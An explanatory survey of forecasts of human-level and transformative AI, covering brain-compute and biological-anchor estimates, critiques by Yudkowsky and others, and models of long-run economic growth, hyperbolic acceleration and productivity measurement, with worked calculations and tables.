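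| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Years to $100 an hour, fast rate | Years to $100 an hour, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | Already reached | Already reached |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 4 | 10–16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 12 | 30–48 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 10^22 | $1 billion | 28 | 70–112 |
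| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 40 | 100–160 |

The spiking-neuron estimate requires the price of compute to fall a thousandfold. That would happen by 2027 at the fast rate and between 2045 and 2063 at the slow one. These dates differ only because the rates are based on price data from different years. At Epoch AI's current rate, a tenfold fall every 5.8 years, the date would be about 2032.

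The date also depends on how cheap the hardware must be before someone builds a human-level AI. Grace put the threshold at $1 million and Moravec put it at $1,000. That difference moves the date by more than a decade, even at the fast rate. Grace's figure seems easier to defend, since a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than the work would be worth.

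### AI Impacts' formula

AI Impacts turned this reasoning into a formula in 2017. It defined human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost, and calculated the number of years until it arrives as

T = log_R(H / C).

H is the computing speed per dollar that would match a human, C is the speed per dollar of current hardware, and R is the factor by which hardware improves each year.

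To find H, AI Impacts took the brain's speed as 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which it had inferred from how fast the brain moves information around. It assumed that a person costs $100 an hour and that hardware lasts three years. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so hardware that costs as much per hour as the person would have a purchase price of $2.6 million. Dividing the brain's speed by this price gives H = 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered C = 0.3 to 30 × 10^9, and R was between 1.16 and 1.78. The extreme cases are

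log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10^10 / 30 × 10^9) = −14 years, and

log₁.₁₆(13 × 10^10 / 0.3 × 10^9) = 41 years.

A negative answer means human-level hardware had already arrived. Both extremes use the slow growth rate, because slower growth moves a past arrival date further back and a future one further ahead. With R = 1.78, the same values of H and C give −3.5 and 10.5 years.

AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions instead of end points. The result was a range of −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of estimates for the brain. AI Impacts gave the narrower set 60% of the weight and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

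Later chip prices suggest that hardware has reached this range. At its 2020 price, NVIDIA's A100 offered a peak of 2.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. This is near the middle of AI Impacts' range for H, although it is for 16-bit arithmetic and excludes the cost of the rest of the computer. GPT-3, the best-known AI model of that year, could not do most human jobs, regardless of cost.

Grace had explained that human-level AI should appear soon after the hardware does if the brain relies on simple algorithms, but that the hardware may make little difference if the brain relies on algorithms nobody has discovered. Passing the threshold without human-level AI is therefore evidence against the idea that only hardware matters. This evidence is only as good as the estimate of the brain's computing power, however, and someone who believes Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figures can reply that hardware is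 still far below the threshold.

### Carey's simulated childhood

AI Impacts' formula covers the cost of running an AI but not of training one. Carey, who estimated in a 2018 post how long anyone could afford to sustain OpenAI's compute trend, also considered what training runs of that size might achieve. He proposed as a milestone the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. He argued that an AI trained with that much compute should be able to learn roughly as much as an 18-year-old has, if it learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data, and started with similar built-in knowledge.

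AI Impacts had collected estimates of the brain's computing speed, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. Eighteen years at that speed comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey had calculated that OpenAI's trend would reach the 18-year milestone within three and a half years, but reaching it took seven because growth in training compute slowed.

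A developer has therefore used roughly as much arithmetic as an eighteen-year brain simulation would need at this level of detail. But Grok 4 doesn't meet Carey's other conditions. It learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people learn much more from each sentence. It can't match an eighteen-year-old at learning new kinds of work, which could mean either that the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s and learns more efficiently, or that it needs far more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Carey's full range for the milestone is 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had passed the low end by 2017.

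At most, Grok 4 rules out the claim that 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for human-level AI whatever the training method. The result also doesn't show that human-level AI is far away. Simulating a brain may take much more computation than the brain itself uses, as Carey pointed out, and better training methods could achieve more with the same FLOP.

Carey considered two larger milestones. The first was based on AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 2.5 million games of Go to become superhuman. Those games would take 285 years at an hour each, and simulating a brain for that long would take 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Compute would reach this level in the spring of 2027 if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4. The second milestone was the evolution of the brain. Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which he expected to remain out of reach for decades. He guessed that building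 a general AI would be easier than simulating evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm, but he couldn't say whether it would be easier or harder than the Go milestone.

### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft report, posted in September 2020, became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the following years. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution, by estimating when a developer will be able to afford the compute to train a single model with that effect.

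Cotra started with the FLOP that such a model would need if a developer trained it with the methods of 2020. She didn't rely on one comparison with the brain, but used six, which she called anchors. These are their median requirements and weights, as given in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
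| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
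| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor resembles Carey's milestone. A direct count gives about 10^27 FLOP, but Cotra thought this was too low because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The figure would also have implied that a model with AlphaStar's compute had a good chance of being transformative, which AlphaStar wasn't. She therefore raised the figure and gave the anchor little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode.

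The neural network anchors have 65% of the weight, so they largely determine the result. Each starts from a network that performs as many FLOP as the brain per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a language model). Cotra estimated how many parameters such a network would have and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The length of each example depends on the effective horizon, the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take weeks when it is learning to run a research project. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Her three ranges for it together cover one second to a billion seconds, and each thousandfold step raises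 the median compute requirement about 300-fold.

The second half of the model estimates what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that:

- better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor;
- the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

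She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP of compute in 2020. This table combines her assumptions, including US GDP growth of 3% a year. It uses 2.5 years for the gain from better methods and ignores the limits on that gain.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP used | Gain from methods | Equivalent FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 4× | 2 × 10^27 |
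| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 16× | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 256× | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^32 | 4,096× | 8 × 10^35 |

The last column passes only the lifetime anchor's median by 2030, but by 2050 it has also passed the medians of the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, so only about half its weight counts when the column reaches its median. Cotra's own calculation gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

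The table also shows why the choice of anchor matters less than one might expect. While budgets are rising, equivalent compute grows about 2.5× a year, so the 300-fold increase from one horizon to the next takes only about six years. Once spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, the same increase takes about ten years.

Cotra warned that the model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when regulation or a lack of suitable data could hold developers back even if they can afford the compute. It probably understates the chance over many decades, because researchers may find a different way to build such AI.

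### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put it at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for a transformative model. She had assumed it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can, and scientific research in particular, but now thought automating most of the work in machine learning research would be enough. In her example, producing an AI scientist would take another ten years of human work, or one year if AI systems made that work ten times faster. Machine learning research also seemed easier to learn with short horizons, because code and small experiments give quick feedback. She therefore gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute, and added a new one for simply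 scaling language models up to about the size of a brain.

She also found that her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 was almost ten times too low. At growth of 2.5× a year, that correction alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

One finding pushed the forecast the other way, toward a later date. In 2022 researchers discovered that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this meant that a given performance took less compute, but it raised the compute requirement in Cotra's model, because she had based the size of the network on the brain and a network of that size now needed more training data. A commenter objected that a more efficient way to scale models shouldn't make anyone expect AI later. This is a fair criticism of the method, since developers care about performance and have no reason to make their networks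 the size of a brain.

Other commenters noticed that the new probabilities imply an average chance of nearly 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year until 2050. Cotra replied that the chance per year is high while spending on compute is rising quickly, and that spending can't keep rising that fast if it doesn't lead to transformative AI. She agreed that the exact numbers might shift if she thought about them more.

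### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a chart, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

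He also thinks the brain is a poor guide to how much computing power human-level AI needs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel on problems that a fast chip could solve step by step with fewer operations. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, and expects its software to be inefficient too. Someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build a mind with less computing power than a brain, though even much more might not be enough for someone who understood it badly.

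Cotra's report anticipated part of this objection, arguing that once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably take that route or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defends the method on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. On this reading, the report gives a rough latest date for transformative AI, and a new method of building it would only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky replied that a method gives a latest date only if it works. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

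That suspicion now looks wrong. Developers have kept improving on GPT-3 with much larger models of the same general kind, though they have also added reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that no new approach has replaced deep learning. It also considers Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates sound. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

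Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away. A half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt says that forecasters always put AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that people using Cotra's model had reached medians from 15 years or less to 40 years, which was his own. This range shows that the model doesn't always produce 30 years, but also that its results depend mostly on the user's judgement. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the model less trustworthy than climate models, which many experts have worked on for decades, but still the best method available.

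Algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important part of the model, but neither side gave it much attention. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transforming the world. Her assumption implies that efficiency improves by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated an improvement of 3× a year for language models.

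Using 3× in the calculation above, with everything else unchanged, gives the 2050 level of equivalent compute by about 2034. This overstates the effect if Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress apply, since methods would have to become several million times as efficient as in 2020. But the calculation shows that one uncertain growth rate can move the median more than the choice between neighbouring anchors. Astral Codex Ten similarly finds that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon brain barely changes the forecast, and considers Cotra's spending and price assumptions fairly accurate. Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for these rates instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

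### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's original model, methods and hardware improve at rates that don't depend on what AI can already do. Tom Davidson's 2023 version allows AI to speed up its own development. AI systems do part of the research alongside human researchers, so methods and chips improve faster, and the next systems can do more of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

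The strength of the loop depends on how much research labour contributes to progress. A commenter on Cotra's update argued that experiments on large models need enormous amounts of compute, and that replacing every human researcher wouldn't make the computers run any faster. Two of the recent benchmark gains Cotra cited came from simple, mostly familiar methods combined with a great deal of compute. If this is typical, automation would speed up research much less than one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

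Growth rates affected Davidson's forecast more than the feedback loop did, which had moved the median by ten years. In 2025 John Crox replaced the model's inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI, in which effective compute grows 10.7× a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median for human-level AI by another thirteen years, to 2030.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 0.4% by 2043

Estimates of the brain's computing power can also support the opposite conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined this as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all economically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took that to include physical work and deployment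 on a large scale. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had come true:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| There are enough chips and electricity | 46% |
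| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%.

The lowest probability, 16%, comes from the price of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 300 times AI Impacts' highest figure. On that basis, current hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expected it to improve by no more than two within 15 years. AI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that AI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale,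 the chance that AI would need a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to their estimate.

Their hardware forecast is cautious but not extreme, since Epoch AI's current figure of 49% growth a year would give an improvement of 2.6 orders of magnitude in 15 years. The estimate for the brain matters more. With Carey's median of 10^18 FLOP/s, the same calculation gives a 44% chance of running an AI for under $25 an hour, but the overall probability rises only to 1.1%. Even if low running costs and enough chips were both certain, it would be about 5%, because the other eight conditions would still have to hold.

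Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They considered whether they had overlooked alternative routes or failed to raise the later probabilities to reflect success in the earlier steps, and concluded that they had done neither. The second conclusion is open to doubt. An AI that learns faster than people could help design robots and chips, yet they give cheap robots only a 60% chance even if such an AI already runs for less than $25 an hour.

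Cotra's 2022 forecast implies a probability of slightly more than 50% by 2043. Much of the gap between that and 0.4% comes from how the two forecasts define their targets. Cotra's revised target was an AI that automates most machine learning research. Such an AI needs no robots, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it.

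## Forecasting from the long history of economic growth

Cotra's draft report also defined transformative AI in economic terms, as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the current rate, according to Open Philanthropy. Such growth would seem very unlikely to a forecaster who looked only at recent decades, but the growth rate has increased many-fold over thousands of years. Some researchers therefore argue that another acceleration wouldn't be surprising, and that AI is the most plausible cause.

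The online post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling after 1975 took longer, at 20 years. Much of the dispute is about how to weigh the long acceleration against the last fifty years.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration through population. The cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people use it, so a larger population should improve technology faster because it has more potential inventors. For most of history, better technology in turn increased the population rather than income per person.

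Kremer wrote output as A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less output than the one before. He then assumed that

- technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person;
- population adjusts until income per person, A × p^(α−1), is back at a fixed level.

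Income can stay fixed only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Combining the two assumptions gives

population growth rate = g × p / (1 − α),

so the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. Kremer tested this on estimates going back to one million BC and found that each additional billion people went with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The last column here applies his regression to his population figures.

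| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year afterwards | Growth from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.00% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is good until the 1960s, when growth stopped rising with population. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, later had faster technological change.

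### Why output reaches infinity at a finite date

The same pattern can be written for output. Suppose the growth rate is g = aY^b, where Y is output and a and b are positive constants. When Y grows at rate g, Y^b grows at rate b × g, and so does the growth rate itself:

dg/dt = b × g².

It follows that 1/g falls by exactly b every year. It starts at 1/g₀, where g₀ is today's growth rate, and reaches zero after

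T = 1 / (b × g₀) years.

At that moment, both growth and output are infinite. With g₀ = 3% and b = 0.5, T is 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years.

| Years from now | Growth per year | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 |
| 66.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

For the first forty years, this growth is hard to distinguish from a mild boom. Most of it comes in the last decade. Only ordinary exponential growth (b = 0) does not reach infinity at a finite date.

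Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population in 1960. They concluded, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Open Philanthropy noted in a post about its research on long-run growth.

### Roodman's random-growth model

That research was by David Roodman. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead let shocks such as a plague or a lucky invention affect all later growth, as in a random walk. Informally, his equation is

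growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is gross world product (the output of the whole world), s is a rate of investment and δ is depreciation. A run of bad shocks can delay the acceleration by centuries, or prevent it. The model gives a probability distribution for output at every date, so Roodman could check how probable the actual figures were.

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from 2019 output, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. If the model is right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Adding older data moves the median to 2060 if the model uses figures for every year since 1950, or to 2041 if it uses only every tenth year. Raising or lowering the ancient estimates by their likely error moves the median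 only to 2043 or 2050.

The date is less robust than those checks suggest. If output diverges 28 years after 2019 and B is 0.55, the formula above requires current growth of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting the same equation from that rate would move the divergence to around 2069. Roodman found the same problem by comparing the historical figures with the model's predictions. Most lie near the middle of the predictions, but those from the height of the industrial revolution are unusually high, and those from 1960 onwards fall increasingly far below the middle.

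Each decade without acceleration also postpones the forecast date. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median forecast was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. With a different series of past output, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He cites Johansen and Sornette, who argue that an infinity in a model shows that someone has extended it beyond the conditions in which it works, and often foreshadows a change of regime. He identifies three things his equation leaves out:

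- Investment takes time. The mathematics assumes that new output instantly becomes new machines and ideas, which is nearly true at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour.
- People would change how much they consume and invest if their circumstances changed radically.
- Production uses up energy and natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production depletes, simulated output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

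He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could grow much faster or collapse. This claim is weaker than a prediction of a specific date, and the evidence supports it better.

### Hanson's growth modes

A smooth acceleration is only one way to describe the past. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, divided history into periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. To join two periods he used the formula

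output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one. With a = 1, the two simply add up. A higher a makes the switch from one to the other more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. His estimates were 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
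|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150× |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250× |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140× |

Hanson extrapolated these speed-ups and estimated that if another growth mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The December version of the paper, Hanson (2000), puts the doubling time in days and says the data only "weakly" suggest that such a mode might appear within a century.

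The sample has only three speed-ups, and one of them compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Brain size isn't a measure of economic output. The result also depends on how the modes are counted. Hanson got almost as good a fit by adding up four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The same extrapolation then gives a doubling time for the next mode of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His method for dating the next transition was also unreliable, since his preferred version gave sample dates of 1976 and 1996, which have both passed.

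The 6.3-year doubling time for industry corresponds to growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson attributed the difference to an unfinished transition from farming to industry. If so, growth should have been rising, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took longer than the one that ended in 1975.

### How much of the history is data

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman relied on overlapping sources. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Hanson adapted DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output back to one million BC, which combined Kremer's population series with Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person since 1820. Roodman used McEvedy and Jones for population and Maddison for income. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found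 that Maddison's own population figures also depend on the 1978 atlas, which he used to fill gaps and drew on heavily for everything before 1500.

The income figures are even weaker. DeLong noticed that income and population growth rose together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, and assumed the same relationship had held since the Stone Age. Roodman objected that the period DeLong drew on was precisely when people were escaping the older pattern. Roodman instead assumed an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and let income rise and fall with population between Maddison's estimates. As a result, income in his series falls after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

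Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such figures can't support a claim about acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at newer archaeological data and found that the best-grounded series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a single jump fits the data at least as well.

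A small error in Kremer's population estimates would be enough to remove the earlier acceleration. By his estimates, population doubled every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times his figure, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, meaning that growth slowed.

Kremer had argued that random errors in the data should weaken his finding, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too high, so small populations seem to grow fast. He also believed that McEvedy and Jones had assumed that population levelled off after each major invention, which would also hide a smooth acceleration. His argument is a reasonable defence against random errors, but not against figures that someone largely made up.

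The longest reply to Garfinkel in the comments accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. But the commenter pointed out that the remaining data still show growth speeding up over very long periods and clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. The three-exponential account has more parameters, so it should fit better, but the commenter thought it fitted the period since 1500 very badly. Much of its appeal comes from the traditional story of two revolutions, which also rests on guesswork about the distant past.

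Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means b = 1 in the formula above. Evidence against b = 1 doesn't rule out a slower acceleration, such as Roodman's estimate of b = 0.55 for output, which would still reach infinity in a finite time.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that a history of separate jumps raises the question of whether another, faster growth mode is possible. Smooth acceleration and Hanson's account differ more in what a forecaster should watch for than in whether growth could speed up again. If acceleration is smooth, the growth rate should already be rising, whereas under Hanson's account it could stay flat until a small, fast-growing sector becomes large enough to affect the total.

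### Why growth stopped accelerating

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. In Kremer's full model, the feedback that accelerates growth ends when extra output stops producing extra inventors. Population can't grow infinitely fast, so as technology speeds up, it eventually grows faster than population and people become richer. Rising incomes at first lead people to have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child.

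What happens next depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In a version of the model that Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, technology grows at the rate

g × p / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement in technology takes more work as the level of technology, A, rises. Technology can then grow at a constant rate only if population grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so technology grows at n / (1 − φ), where n is population growth. With n = 1% and φ = 0.5, that is 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth falls toward zero.

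*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that steady growth since the late nineteenth century is compatible with the older acceleration, because models in which ideas get harder to find predict acceleration only if higher output leads to more people. One weakness of this explanation is that US income per person kept growing at much the same rate while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman considers steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. However, researchers can become a larger share of the population for a long time, which may have made up for slower population growth.

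### How AI could restore the feedback

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Davidson notes that labour, capital and technology all used to increase with output, but labour stopped doing so once people no longer had more children as they got richer. AI could make labour increase with output again, because a company can spend revenue on chips to run more AI workers.

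The effect can be shown with a standard production function:

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where K is capital and L is labour. If a country doubles its capital while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23%, and each further doubling of capital takes a larger share of output. If AI systems can do all the work, the country can double K and L together, and output doubles too. Some of the extra output can then pay for AI researchers who raise A, so output more than doubles and the next round is faster. This is Kremer's feedback with chips in place of children, and chips take much less time to produce than adults do.

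Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar result in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

None of this comes from extrapolating a trend. The historical data give at most a reason to believe that the feedback once operated. Whether it would operate again depends on how fully AI can replace workers, which past output data can't measure. Roodman's 2047 is therefore not a forecast of when AI will arrive, and its closeness to Cotra's 2050 doesn't independently confirm her date.

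### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

If ideas keep getting harder to find, adding researchers may not make up for it. Using US data collected by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman estimated that each time technology doubles, a given research budget adds only an eighth as much to it. In his example economy, where every input responds to output, the budget's contribution would have to fall to about one five-hundredth with each doubling to produce stability. An economy with fully automated labour would resemble his example more closely than today's does.

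In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) offer newer evidence for slow growth. They found that total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain, rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages across countries and periods. An increase worth 1% today would be worth only 0.5% once productivity has doubled. On its own, this pattern implies that growth gradually slows. But Kremer had shown that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology while population still responds to output, growth rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so it still accelerates. The new result is therefore good evidence about economies whose workforce doesn't grow with output, but weaker evidence about an economy whose workforce does.

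Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because they apply even if AI is extremely productive. Suppose AI does tasks that make up 90% of the economy and people do the other 10%, and neither kind of work can easily replace the other. Hanson's formula covers this case when a is negative. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a = −1, an unlimited supply of AI work raises output at most tenfold. With a = −0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. Small differences in how easily one kind of work replaces the other therefore change the limit greatly, and nobody can measure them for AI systems that don't exist yet.

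A limit on the level of output doesn't rule out a period of very fast growth. At 30% a year, output rises tenfold in just under nine years. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. The commenter who replied to Garfinkel described how such growth might begin with an automated sector that doubles every year or two. The sector would hardly show in world output until it made up a tenth of the economy, when it would add about five percentage points to annual growth. A year or two later, it would add about ten.

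## Using productivity and revenue data to forecast AI or test forecasts

Models of explosive growth describe an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. Well before that point, AI should let people produce more per hour, so economists look for early signs of this in productivity statistics and use the same statistics to check forecasts of how much AI will contribute. AI companies' revenue responds faster but is harder to verify.

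### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, so it rises only when the economy gets more from the same inputs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the figures for private US businesses outside farming. In 2025 capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. The Bureau put the growth of combined inputs at 1.7%, which implies a weight of about 0.38 for capital:

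0.38 × 2.7% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 1.7%.

Output grew 2.6%, leaving 0.8% for TFP after rounding.

The Bureau also divides the growth of labour productivity into three parts, here in percentage points:

| Source of growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | 3.0 | 2.2 |

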